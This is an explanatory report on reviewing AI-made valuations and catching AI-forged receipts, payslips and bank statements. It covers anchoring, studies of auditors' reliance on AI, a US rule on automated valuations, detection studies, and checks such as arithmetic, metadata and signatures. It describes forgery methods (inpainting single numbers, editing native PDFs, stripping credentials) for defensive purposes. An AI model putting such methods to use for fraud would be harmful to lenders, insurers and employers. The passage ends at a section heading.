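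How to treat debt depends on whether the forecast shows cash flow before or after interest. Cash flow before interest belongs to both lenders and shareholders, so the analyst has to subtract the debt from its value to find what the shares are worth. Omitting this step would give $12.50 a share. Cash flow after interest belongs to shareholders alone, so subtracting the debt from its value would count the debt twice.

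Checking the implied multiple takes longer because the reviewer has to choose comparable companies. At 2,500, the retailer is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. If similar retailers trade at 14 to 20 times, the note needs to include a reason for the higher multiple. The reviewer can also compare the forecast with the company's own record. If cash flow has grown about 3% a year for a decade and the operating margin has never passed 9%, a forecast of 5% growth and a 12% margin needs a specific reason, such as the closure of loss-making shops.

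The sensitivity test shows how much the answer moves when the assumptions do. These are the values of the business, in millions of dollars, around a more modest growth rate of 3%:

| | Growth 2% | Growth 3% | Growth 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discount rate 8%** | 1,667 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| **Discount rate 9%** | 1,429 | 1,667 | 2,000 |
| **Discount rate 10%** | 1,250 | 1,429 | 1,667 |

An error of one percentage point in each rate can raise the value in the middle of the grid by 50% or cut it by 25%. Once debt is subtracted, the shares are worth between $4.25 and $10.50, and only one of the nine combinations, in the top right-hand corner, justifies paying $8.75. The reviewer can't tell from the grid which combination is right, but she can see that a "buy" recommendation depends on that one.

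### Errors that pass every test

A valuation can be too high even when each assumption is defensible. If next year's cash flow is raised from 100 to 105, the discount rate is cut from 9% to 8.5% and growth is raised from 3% to 3.5%, the value rises by 26% to 2,100. Few reviewers would object to any one of these changes, and the resulting multiple of 20 is still within the range for similar retailers. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to notice that all three changes raise the value. This may matter for AI valuations, since the agents' target prices in Haque and colleagues' test also tended to be too high, though a weak market could have the same effect.

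Errors can also cancel out. A discount rate of 10% with growth of 4% gives the same valuation, 1,667, as 9% with 3%, so comparing the total with other companies' valuations won't reveal that either rate is wrong. If someone later corrects only the discount rate, the error in the growth rate will distort the total.

Comparisons with history fail when the business has changed. A retailer's forecast margin of 8.4% may match its ten-year average, but the forecast will be wrong if the landlord of its most profitable shops is about to double the rent. Comparisons with other companies fail when investors are overpaying for the whole industry. To catch these errors, the reviewer needs to know something about the business or the market that isn't in the spreadsheet.

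### The pull of a number already on the page

Reviewers usually see a valuation before they have formed a view of their own. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked property agents and students to tour a house and estimate its value. Participants all received the same information except for the listing price. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754.

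The listing prices were $30,000 apart and the valuations $14,550 apart, so about 49% of the difference carried over. Researchers call this percentage an anchoring index. At 0% the first number has no effect, and at 100% estimates move with it dollar for dollar. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% among property agents, despite their expertise.

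The agents had reason to use the listing price. Listing prices usually contain some information, because the seller knows the house, and the agents couldn't know that the researchers had varied this one. An AI valuation also looks informative and comes with pages of supporting analysis, so it could plausibly influence a reviewer in a similar way, though neither experiment tested that. A reviewer can partly protect herself by working out a rough C / (r − g) before she opens the AI's valuation.

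### Auditors who gave the AI too little weight

Auditors often use AI valuations as a second opinion when a company values its own assets, such as a patent or loan book. An auditor may dismiss the audit firm's AI system even when its figure is right. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found in *Man Versus Machine* that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a company's estimate when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The gap was widest when the company had used relatively objective inputs.

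An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors from the Big 4 accounting firms. Each played the auditor of a bank estimating its loan losses, which depended on the value of the property securing the loans. The property appraisals were out of date. To update them, the audit firm had consulted three property price indices, and the bank only the two most aggressive. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All participants read the same evidence, but some were told it came from the firm's valuation specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

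When the bank had applied market data uniformly to all its loans, auditors proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if the evidence came from specialists and $11.2 million if it came from the AI. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgment instead, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, too close to count as a difference. The bank's orderly method apparently reassured the auditors, although management could still slant the result by choosing the indices. To explain this, the paper cites earlier research showing that auditors like to verify an estimate piece by piece, which makes them more likely to overlook or explain away conflicting evidence. The list of tests above carries the same risk if a reviewer ticks off each row without asking whether the total makes sense.

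The result depends on excluding 29 people who gave wrong answers about the set-up. If they are included, the effect of the bank's method no longer differs significantly between AI and human evidence. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it every week may react differently.

### The label on the system

In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) tested whether auditors' reliance on a system depends on what kind of system they think it is. The 100 auditors had an average of seven and a half years' experience. The case was a DCF valuation of an oil and gas company's drilling patent. The company had already written off $13.2 million of the patent's value, but the audit firm's system forecast slower revenue growth and implied a further loss of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the system learned and adapted over time,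 and others read that its methods were fixed. The researchers also varied how widely forecasts of natural gas prices disagreed, while keeping the average forecast the same.

| Average correction proposed, out of $10.5 million | Learning system | Fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| Gas price forecasts disagree widely | $6.59 million | $4.97 million |
| Gas price forecasts broadly agree | $5.74 million | $6.73 million |

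All four groups settled between the company's figure and the system's. When the forecasts disagreed, auditors gave more weight to the system that supposedly learned, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.06 on a one-tailed test). The researchers had described both systems as well tested and approved by the firm, and both gave the same estimate, so the auditors were responding to a description, with no evidence that one version was more accurate. The preference is still defensible, because a system that adapts might cope better with a volatile market.

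In a second experiment, 145 people with business degrees, recruited online, forecast the patent's sales, and a spreadsheet turned their forecasts into a value. They then saw the system's estimate and could revise their own. Again they relied more on the learning system when gas prices were uncertain. The system's estimate was always 20% below whatever the participant had entered, so anyone who moved towards it was relying on a number that no valuation model had produced. Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025) reports the work's publication in *The Accounting Review*. In it, Ulla concludes that the way a firm describes its system can significantly change how much people rely on it.

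These experiments measured how far people moved towards a figure, but had no known correct value to compare it with. None of the researchers planted a faulty growth rate in an AI valuation and counted how many reviewers found it. The experiments therefore don't provide a detection rate or show whether the auditors should have accepted more of the system's correction or less.

### The US rule on automated home valuations

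Many mortgage lenders value so many homes that they use an automated valuation model (AVM), which estimates a home's price from data such as recent sales nearby. If the estimate is too high, the home may not cover the loan when the borrower defaults. Six US agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), issued a rule on these models that took effect on 1 October 2025, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The rule applies to lenders, and to issuers that package mortgages into securities, when they use a model to value a borrower's main home, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains.

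These firms must adopt policies and control systems designed to make their models meet five standards. Under the official text, eCFR's *Quality control standards*, the controls have to:

- give firms good reason to trust the estimates;
- guard against anyone tampering with the data;
- try to keep people with a stake in the result from influencing it;
- include tests and reviews of a random sample of valuations;
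- keep the models within the laws against discrimination.

Congress had already mandated the first four, and the agencies added the last. They worried that a biased model could do widespread harm because one model can value many homes.

The rule sets no maximum error and doesn't require a person to check each valuation. Some commenters asked for fixed standards of testing and confidence, but the agencies let each firm design controls to suit its size and risks. Random sampling works better for homes than it would for a drilling patent, because many homes sell soon afterwards and the lender can compare the estimate with the price. A sample can reveal that a model overvalues a whole district, which a reviewer looking at one house would probably miss. But sampling won't stop the model from overvaluing an individual house with recent damage, such as a collapsed roof.

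The rule doesn't cover an AVM that a licensed appraiser consults, because the appraiser has to reach a conclusion she can support independently. It also doesn't cover an AVM that a lender uses only to review a finished appraisal. The agencies reasoned that the appraisal determines the value and the review is a separate control, although some commenters wanted the same standards for both. A lender could therefore use a poor model to check its appraisers without breaking this rule.

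The rule does apply when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored buyers of mortgages, use an AVM to decide whether a lender may skip the appraisal. They, not the lender, are then responsible for the model's quality. If the lender skips the appraisal, no appraiser values the home for that loan, so one fewer person can catch an error in the model.

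## Can reviewers see that a document has been manipulated?

A mortgage lender relies on the borrower's documents as well as on the value of the home, and the borrower may have falsified those documents. A reviewer who doubts a bank statement can look at it more closely, but whether this helps depends partly on how the forger made it.

### Three ways to forge a document with AI

A forger can use an image generator to create a complete document, such as a photograph of a restaurant receipt that never existed. The generator has to make up the paper, lighting, address and every price, and it can get any of them wrong.

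A forger can also start with a photograph of a genuine receipt and have an AI tool repaint one small area, such as the total, which researchers call inpainting. The rest of the picture still shows the real document, including its creases and shadows. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) describes 4,061 such images, in which two AI image editors changed numbers on real receipts and forms in nine languages.

Bank statements and payslips often arrive as native PDFs, which store text as characters, fonts and positions instead of as a picture. A tool can replace the characters in a name and keep the font, so the false name appears on screen just as the true one would.

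Four studies from 2026 tested whether people notice edited or fabricated material. Ren and colleagues used edited native PDFs in the loan-document experiment described earlier. *When the Forger Is the Judge* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues) used locally altered images, and *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues) used wholly fabricated receipts. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef) used fabricated photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes.

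| | Kind of forgery | Who judged | Genuine items | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Edited native PDFs | 3 experienced underwriters or loan processors | None | 14 of 132 judgements contained a concern traceable to an edit |
| Wu and colleagues | Locally altered images | 120 people | One in each pair | 50.1% of 365 choices correct |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fabricated receipts | 30 crowdsourced annotators | 300 of 1,235 images | Average realism score of 2.60 for fakes and 4.47 for genuine receipts, out of 5 |
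| Tan and colleagues | Fabricated photographs, including receipts | 136 members of the public | 10 of each person's 20 images | 64.8% of verdicts correct |

### What experienced reviewers noticed

The files in Ren and colleagues' experiment all came from 47 genuine documents that banks, brokers, employers and other issuers had sent to the paper's first author. The AI agents turned them into packages for three invented applicants, one for each reviewer, without changing any amount, date or balance. The 14 concerns traceable to an edit, 10.6% of the judgements, were all about mismatched identifying numbers.

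The agents made mistakes of their own that the reviewers could find. On some statements, the account number in the summary ended in different digits from the one in the detailed pages. Some tax forms for the same applicant had different taxpayer numbers. The researchers knew about these mismatches and left them in.

| Mismatch available to the reviewer | Judgements | Concern traceable to an edit |
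|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between this file and others in the package | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers noticed mismatched numbers about two times in five when both were in the same file, but only about one time in sixteen when they were in different files. Of the five concerns they raised about mismatches across files, three were about taxpayer numbers and two were about balance letters whose account number no longer matched the brokerage statement. Nobody reported that account numbers on the payslips differed from those on the bank statements.

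The experiment can't show that reviewers would never catch a forger who uses the same false numbers throughout. Most of the 31 files in the last row were credit-card statements, so the type of document may have mattered as much as the missing clue. Reviewers with a fully consistent package might also have found something else or contacted the bank. And a forger who inflates a balance has to make the transactions add up, a difficulty that didn't arise here because no amounts changed.

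On seven savings statements, reviewers who reported the account mismatch also said that transactions looked cropped or edited, or that the background was inconsistent. But the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. No reviewer mentioned that the bookmarks in some pay stubs still contained the original holder's name, though their PDF viewers may not have displayed the bookmarks.

The 10.6% is a weak guide to what lenders catch. It comes from three people, and each saw a different package, so a careless reviewer and a difficult package would look the same in the results. One reviewer also reported mislabelling some results and sent a corrected spreadsheet, which changed 18 verdicts from Suspicious to Clear. Because the study was so small, that one correction cut the share of the 132 files marked Suspicious from 25% (33 files) to about 11% (15 files).

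A lender also makes one decision per applicant rather than judging each file separately. The reviewers raised fourteen concerns across three packages, an average of almost five per applicant, and one confirmed mismatch might be enough to stop a loan. But Ren and colleagues pooled the reviewers' results, so it isn't clear whether every applicant would have faced questions or whether one reviewer raised most of the concerns.

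Nobody told the reviewers about the forgery, which made the task more like ordinary work. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a lack of suspicion as much as a lack of ability. The same reviewers might have found more if someone had asked them directly which files were forged. But because the packages contained no genuine files, nobody knows how many honest applicants they would then have accused.

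### Choosing between the original and the altered copy

Wu and colleagues used GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI image model, to change details such as totals, dates and transaction numbers on retail receipts and business forms. This produced more than 3,000 forgeries, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. In 365 paired choices between a forgery and its original, 120 people were right 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With that many choices, luck could shift the result by about five percentage points either way, so people may be slightly better than guessing on these images, but not much better.

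Seeing the original next to the altered copy helps less than one might expect. Someone comparing two copies of a receipt can see that one total is $41.20 and the other $47.20, but the comparison doesn't reveal which is false unless the altered digits look wrong. Adding up the items might show which total is correct, but it wouldn't expose a false date. Participants made only about three choices each, so they had little chance to learn what GPT-Image-2's alterations look like.

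Two programs that look for traces of editing, TruFor and DocTamper, did little better. They scored 0.599 and 0.585 on what appears to be a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) gives a likely reason. Conventional detectors rely on the sharp boundaries and small irregularities that traditional editing leaves around the altered area, but AI editing can remove these. ChannelNews reports that GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own fakes as genuine, and that more detailed prompts made its results worse.

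Newer detectors may do better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that its detector reached 95.77% accuracy on GPT-Image-2 images. Those images seem to be wholly generated, not real receipts with one false number, so the detector may do worse on the kind of forgery that Wu and colleagues tested. On sets of tampered documents, the detector averaged 78.7, compared with 67.4 for the best of three older methods.

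### People who saw the difference and missed the sums

People found fabricated receipts easier to recognise, at least when the images came from an older generator. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the text of 935 receipts from shops such as Walmart and CVS, then had GPT-Image-1 turn each text into a photograph of a crumpled receipt. They added 300 genuine receipts from public collections. Thirty annotators rated how real the images looked on a scale of 1 to 5, and rated the fakes 1.87 points lower on average than the genuine receipts. Five AI models rated the same images, and the largest gap among them was 1.38 points, from Claude Sonnet 4.

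Two of the models were nevertheless better than the annotators at sorting the receipts into real and fake. Part of the explanation is that nobody asked the annotators to sort them. They rated appearance only, typically for 14 seconds per image, and the researchers then counted every receipt with a score of 3 or lower as a "fake" verdict. A different cut-off gives different results:

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | d′ |
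|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, 2 or lower counts as fake | 48.5% | 6.0% | 0.644 | 1.5 |
| Annotators, 3 or lower (the cut-off used) | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 | 1.9 |
| Annotators, 4 or lower | 93.1% | 30.7% | 0.917 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 | 1.8 |
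| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 | 0.9 |

F1 is the score Zhang and colleagues emphasise. It combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

F1 is a poor guide here because 76% of the images were fake. Calling every receipt fake would score 0.862, slightly more than the annotators did at the chosen cut-off. Moving the cut-off to 4 would put the annotators ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash on F1. Sensitivity, shown in the last column and calculated with the formula given earlier, changes much less with the cut-off. The annotators score between 1.5 and 2.0 at these three cut-offs, well behind Claude and Gemini, so those two models distinguished fake receipts from real ones better.

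Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' lead to arithmetic. The image generator draws digits as shapes without calculating, so the items on a receipt may add up to $24.74 while the printed subtotal is $24.99. Someone judging that receipt by its typeface and paper would accept it as real. Claude reported an arithmetic error on 97.2% of the fakes and Gemini on 85.9%, while Llama 4 Scout, which missed most of the fakes, reported one on only 10.4%. These figures come from the models' own reports, and the researchers acknowledge that the dataset has no independently verified arithmetic to check them against.

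Arithmetic probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers ran a simulation that discarded every receipt a model had caught through arithmetic alone, Claude's F1 fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, still above the annotators' 0.852. Claude had other evidence, such as implausible addresses (some fakes came from "Anytown, USA") and goods that the shop wouldn't sell. The annotators could have used the same clues, but their instructions confined them to appearance. A bookkeeper with a calculator would also have found the wrong subtotal. The study therefore compared people who judged only appearance with models that also checked the arithmetic and the address.

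A forger can remove the arithmetic clue by correcting the figures before using the receipt. Zhang and colleagues expect this clue to become less useful as generators improve, and all their fakes came from OpenAI models that GPT-Image-2 has since overtaken. They also report that each human annotator rated about 100 images, but their counts of single and repeated ratings imply roughly 1,377 ratings in total, or 46 per person.

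### The cost of suspicion

Tan and colleagues measured how often people reject genuine images and how often they miss fakes. They collected 200 genuine photographs in ten categories, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made a new picture from the description, for a total of 1,200 fakes. The participants had no specialist training and knew that some images might be AI-generated. They couldn't zoom in. They were allowed to answer "unsure" and did so 5.4% of the time.

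Leaving those answers out, participants flagged 65.4% of the fakes and 35.8% of the genuine images. They caught 93.0% of the fakes generated by Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues describe the last two results as indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too harsh. Someone who flagged images at random, at the rate participants flagged genuine ones, would have caught only about 36% of the fakes. Averaging the Gemini result with the 64.2% of genuine images that participants accepted gives an accuracy of about 56%, which is a little better than chance but still useless for deciding whether to pay a claim.

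Participants wrongly called 51.3% of real receipts and lists synthetic, the highest false-alarm rate of any category. They also caught 70.9% of the fake ones, close to the best rate in the study, but largely because they called more images in this category synthetic, whether real or fake. Their ability to tell the two apart was lower than usual, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 for receipts and lists, compared with 0.8 for all images. The 51.3% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from 119 judgements of at most 20 images, with a reported margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

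The participants' explanations help account for this. Those who rejected genuine receipts mentioned creases that didn't join up naturally, paper that wasn't a clean rectangle, and text out of line. Receipts from a thermal printer often look like that after a day in a pocket. Telling people to examine the text more carefully probably wouldn't help, because most already did. Tan and colleagues suggest training people to tell ordinary wear from the marks of AI generation, but they didn't test such training. Slower answers weren't more accurate. The fastest fifth, with a median time of 12 seconds, were right 72.0% of the time, and the slowest fifth, at about two minutes, were right 60.6% of the time. The most likely reason is that people spent longest on the hardest images.

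At this rate of false alarms, most of the receipts that office staff flagged would be genuine. Suppose a company receives 10,000 expense receipts, 100 of them fake, and its staff perform as these participants did on receipts. They would catch 71 fakes and question about 5,080 genuine receipts, so only one flag in 73 would be correct. The true share of fakes may be below 1%. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* reports that a co-founder of AppZen, a company whose software screens expense claims, described fakes as an extremely small percentage of all receipts. AppZen did find that AI tools had produced 70.8% of the fake receipts it detected by mid-May 2026, compared with none in March 2025. Those figures exclude any fakes its software missed, and they don't measure how common fake receipts are.

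A false alarm may delay an honest employee's reimbursement and lead to an unpleasant conversation. A borrower may miss out on a house if the lender spends two weeks investigating a genuine payslip. If an insurer rejects a real photograph of a flooded kitchen, a customer with no other proof may not be paid.

The AI models that Tan and colleagues tested made the opposite error. Across 800 decisions on genuine images, the four models never called one synthetic, but on average they missed 56% of the fakes and 94% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also tended to miss different images than people did. People were least accurate on receipts, while the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, was most accurate on them, getting 90.0% right. Three specialised detectors caught between none and 9.2% of the fakes, far fewer than the models did.

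These rates don't carry over directly to underwriters. An underwriter sees many genuine statements from the same few banks and may know what normal wear and layout look like. She also has the rest of the file and can enlarge the page or ask the applicant a question, while Tan and colleagues' participants saw a single small picture with no history. Some of this would reduce false alarms, although the experienced reviewers in the loan-document study also mistook a bank's ordinary shading for a sign of editing. But nobody warns an underwriter that today's files contain fakes, so she may flag fewer of them than the participants did. Nobody has tested both groups on the same documents, so it isn't known how much experience helps.

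### The company behind three of the studies

The loan-document study, the GPT-Image-2 study and *GPT4o-Receipt* all have authors linked to the document-fraud detection company Scam AI. Ren and colleagues state that they are its employees. The corresponding author of *GPT4o-Receipt* gives a company email address. Several people worked on both the loan-document study and the GPT-Image-2 study. The company lists the forgeries from both image studies among its datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

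A company in this business benefits when people seem unable to recognise forgeries. The results may still be right, but this incentive matters most where one person's judgement shaped them. In the loan-document study, the first author supplied the original documents and alone decided whether each concern traced back to an edit. Outsiders can't repeat that step because the raw files are private. They can check more of the two image studies, because the company offers both sets of forgeries to researchers who register.

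The company's commercial interest matters less because Tan and colleagues, at the Université de Montréal and McGill University, also found that people did badly on output from the newest generators. Ren and colleagues also do not claim that their employer's product, or any other, would have caught the forged loan files. But the only study of experienced loan reviewers comes from the company, and no independent team has repeated it.

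### An accountant who hasn't been fooled

Some practitioners think the danger is exaggerated. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), says in its *Expenses fraud* (2025), "I've yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." He looks for missing details such as dates, VAT numbers and store numbers, and for receipts that are too perfect. He says the wear and tear AI adds is often uniform, while real receipts have smudges and folds that are hard to imitate. He held the same view in ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), where he describes AI-made creases and shadows as generally a bit "off" on close inspection.

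Arun Chauhan, a lawyer quoted in the same 2025 ICAEW article, disagrees, saying that the fakes can be very difficult to detect. In a software vendor's poll reported by Accounting Today, 32% of finance professionals said they couldn't recognise a fake AI receipt. The poll measured confidence, so some of the other 68% may overestimate their ability.

If a fake receipt had fooled Pay, he would remember it as genuine unless someone else had recognised it as fake. The fakes he knows about are therefore probably the less convincing ones.

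Some of the research nevertheless supports him. The annotators in *GPT4o-Receipt* saw a clear difference between fabricated and genuine receipts, and the missing or false details on Pay's list resemble the clues that helped the best models. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several publicly available image generators and concluded that they could imitate the surface of an identity document but not its structure or the features that forensic experts examine. This finding is more reassuring for passports that experts examine than for receipts that managers approve on their phones.

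Pay's advice about creases is riskier. Tan and colleagues' participants also looked for unnatural creases, and they rejected half of the real receipts. Pay has seen far more receipts and may judge wear much better, but no experiment has tested that. His advice also applies only to fabricated images. If someone repaints one number in a photograph of a real receipt, the creases and smudges are still real, and a bank statement downloaded as a PDF never had any. Pay could therefore be right that he recognises fabricated receipts, even though the people in Wu and colleagues' study were guessing, because they were looking at altered copies of real ones.

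A fair test would give experienced accountants and underwriters a large set of mostly genuine documents, including some badly crumpled receipts. The rest would be fabricated images, locally altered images and edited PDFs, all made with current tools, with separate results for each kind. Reviewers would give a verdict and a reason for every document. Only half the reviewers would know that the set contained forgeries, which would show whether people miss forgeries because they can't detect them or because they don't suspect them. For the PDFs, Ren and colleagues propose comparing packages with mismatched numbers to packages that are consistent throughout, and recording when reviewers ask an issuer for confirmation.

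If the accountants caught most of the fabricated receipts and rejected few genuine ones, that would support Pay. If they did no better than Tan and colleagues' participants, Pay's record would more likely mean that he had missed some fakes. With 300 genuine receipts spread over many reviewers, researchers could measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about two and a half percentage points. Researchers with no detection product to sell would be best placed to run the study.

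## Which checks expose a forged document that looks genuine?

If a forged document looks genuine, a reviewer has to test something other than its appearance. The table lists five checks a bank or audit team can make, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | How an honest document can fail | What a consistent forgery can pass with | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
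| Recompute totals and running balances | The numbers agree with each other | Rounding, a missing page, a correction to last month's pay | False figures that add up | Loan processor, junior auditor or software |
| Reconcile names, account numbers and tax identifiers across the file | The documents could belong to the same person | A new surname, a second account, masked digits | The same false details in every document | Underwriter or auditor who has the whole file |
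| Inspect the file's structure and editing history | No trace of a later change | The applicant merged, compressed or scanned it | A file in which no history survives | Fraud specialist or screening software |
| Verify a signature or provenance credential | Who signed the content, and that nobody has changed it since | The issuer doesn't sign, or an app removed the credential | A valid credential on a picture of a false document | Any reviewer with the right software |
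| Get the record from the issuer | What the issuer has on its books | An outdated record or a clerical error | Very little, unless the issuer takes part or the presenter controls the channel | Verification team or auditor |

As with valuations, the quickest checks come first, but a file can pass the first four and still be false.

### A loan file that adds up

Suppose a man applies for a US mortgage and sends three documents that look genuine: a payslip for March, a bank statement for the same month, and last year's W-2, the form on which an employer reports an employee's annual pay and taxes.

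The underwriter starts with the arithmetic. The payslip shows gross pay of $6,000, less $459 for Social Security and Medicare and $741 for income taxes, which leaves the printed net pay of $4,800. The $459 is correct, since employees pay 7.65% of wages towards those two programmes. The W-2 shows wages of $72,000, which is twelve times $6,000. On the bank statement, the opening balance of $2,310 plus credits of $4,150 minus debits of $3,905 equals the closing balance of $2,555. Recomputing catches people who change one number and forget the others that depend on it, but it finds no errors here.

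Next she compares the documents with each other. The payslip and the W-2 show the same name, employer tax number and Social Security number, and the payslip and the bank statement show the same account number. The experienced reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study caught only mismatches of this kind. A lender can make the comparison easier by having software copy every name and number in the package into one list.

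But the payslip shows pay of $4,800, while the employer's deposit is $4,150. The applicant says the other $650 goes straight to his savings account at a different bank, and he sends a savings statement that shows the deposit.

Many people split their pay like this. But a monthly salary of $5,000 would also produce a deposit of $4,150 after $850 in taxes. If that is the real salary, somebody has raised the pay on both the payslip and the W-2. A lender that caps monthly debt payments at 36% of gross income would allow $2,160 on the higher salary and $1,800 on the lower one.

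The savings statement can't settle the question, because it also came from the applicant. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI images in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. A generator can produce several matching pictures from the same reference image, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is true.

### What the file's history adds

A PDF often records which program made it and when it was created and last changed. Some programs save changes by adding them to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier version inside. A fraud specialist can look for earlier versions of a payslip, and one showing lower pay would be strong evidence of forgery. The specialist can also compare the file's internal structure with that of other payslips from the same payroll company.

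Most findings are weaker than that. In this file, the payslip's properties list a consumer PDF editor and a date two days before the application. The applicant says he used the program to join two pages, which is normal before uploading a document. Honest applicants also compress files or photograph paper copies, and the new file may then have none of the original's history.

A file without suspicious history therefore proves little. IBTimes UK's *Cantor Group Head Arrested Over Alleged $100M Bank Fraud* reports a criminal case over nearly $100 million a bank lent to Cantor Group, a property lender. Prosecutors allege that the bank received altered title insurance policies that made Cantor appear to have first claim on the properties, although other creditors ranked ahead of it. The policies allegedly reached the bank as scans, and a scan contains no record of edits to the original file.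 According to the affidavit, discrepancies came up, but the borrower explained them away on calls and in a spreadsheet. Mahender Makhijani, who controls Cantor, pleaded not guilty in July 2026. Whatever the court decides, the insurer that wrote the policies was a better source for their contents than the scans or the borrower.

### How well software finds AI alterations

If a document arrives as a photograph or scan, a detector can search the image for traces of AI. *AIForge-Doc* tested this on receipts and forms in which AI had changed a single number. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random forgery higher than a random genuine image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

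TruFor, a general detector of edited images, scored 0.751, compared with the 0.96 its developers had reported on a standard set of edited photographs. DocTamper's detector, built for documents, scored 0.563, down from 0.98 on its own test images, and GPT-4o scored 0.509. The altered number typically took up 0.9% of the picture, and DocTamper's detector almost never marked the right spot. The area it marked overlapped the altered area by 2%, down from 71% on its own test images, so its warning would not show a reviewer where to look.

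TruFor, one of three automated detectors tested in *AIForge-Doc*, would rank a forged image above a genuine one three times out of four, so the paper's conclusion that such detectors can't distinguish AI-forged values from real ones is too strong. A lender could use TruFor's scores to decide which files to examine first, but not to reject anyone. This advantage may not last, because TruFor did little better than guessing on more recent alterations made by GPT-Image-2. None of the three detectors had been trained on these forgeries, and training might help, as it has with AI-altered text on shop signs and menus. One of the paper's authors works at the detection company Scam AI.

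*Beyond Natural Images* tested six detectors on AI-made photographs, with each detector set to flag 5% of genuine photographs by mistake. The best detector caught 59% of the fake documents and 73% of the fake ordinary scenes, while the worst caught 5% of the fake documents. Even with the best one, a lender would question one genuine document in twenty and miss about two fakes in five. The fake documents were photographs that an image generator had redrawn, so the rates may differ for other forgeries, such as an original with one false number.

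Part of the trouble is that detectors often examine only the middle of an image, which in a document may be blank paper. *Beyond Natural Images* found that traces of AI were easier to detect in areas with a lot of text. When the researchers scored 25 different areas of each AI-made document on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest score was on average 0.33 above the score for the centre, compared with 0.24 for ordinary scenes. Checking the whole page would therefore catch more fakes, but also give a genuine page more chances to set off a false alarm.

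*DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for both visual traces of forgery and contradictions in the text. The paper's example is a forged baseball card with a batting average of .381, although 135 hits in 480 attempts is about .281. The card also gives the player's birth year as 1987 and the start of their professional career as 1992. The team, from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, reports that the system scored 41.4% higher than specialised systems and 23.4% higher than GPT-4o on one public set of images. But the company tested its own system, and the score combines finding a forgery, marking its location and explaining it, so it isn't a detection rate. The applicant's payslip contains no contradictions, so such a system could rely only on visual traces.

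All three benchmarks use images, so they don't measure how well software detects changed text in native PDFs. The forgeries in Ren and colleagues' loan packages are of this kind, and they contain no AI-made pixels to find.

### Signatures and content credentials

An issuer can also protect a document in advance with a digital signature. The issuer signs the content with a secret key, and verification fails if anyone later alters the signed part. The reviewer has to check whose signature it is, because a valid signature from an unknown signer shows only that the content hasn't changed since that person signed it.

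Suppose the applicant's main bank signs its statements and the signature is valid. The underwriter now knows that the $4,150 deposit is real, which she couldn't establish from the earlier checks. The payslip and W-2 are unsigned, so she still doesn't know whether the deposit is his whole pay or part of it.

C2PA is a standard for attaching signed information about how someone created and edited a file. This information is useful when it points to forgery. For example, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 adds a C2PA credential and an invisible watermark called SynthID to its pictures, so finding them in a supposed photograph of a receipt is a reason to question it. Their absence is weak evidence either way. Reviewers should generally not expect a payslip to have a credential, and Wu, Li and colleagues note that converting a file or taking a screenshot can remove one. Models that people run on their own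 computers also lack the safeguards of online services.

Wu, Li and colleagues stress that a valid credential can document how someone produced a file, but not whether the event shown in the file took place. A credential on a photograph of a payslip, for example, could show that a camera took the picture, but not that the employer paid the wages.

### Getting the record from its source

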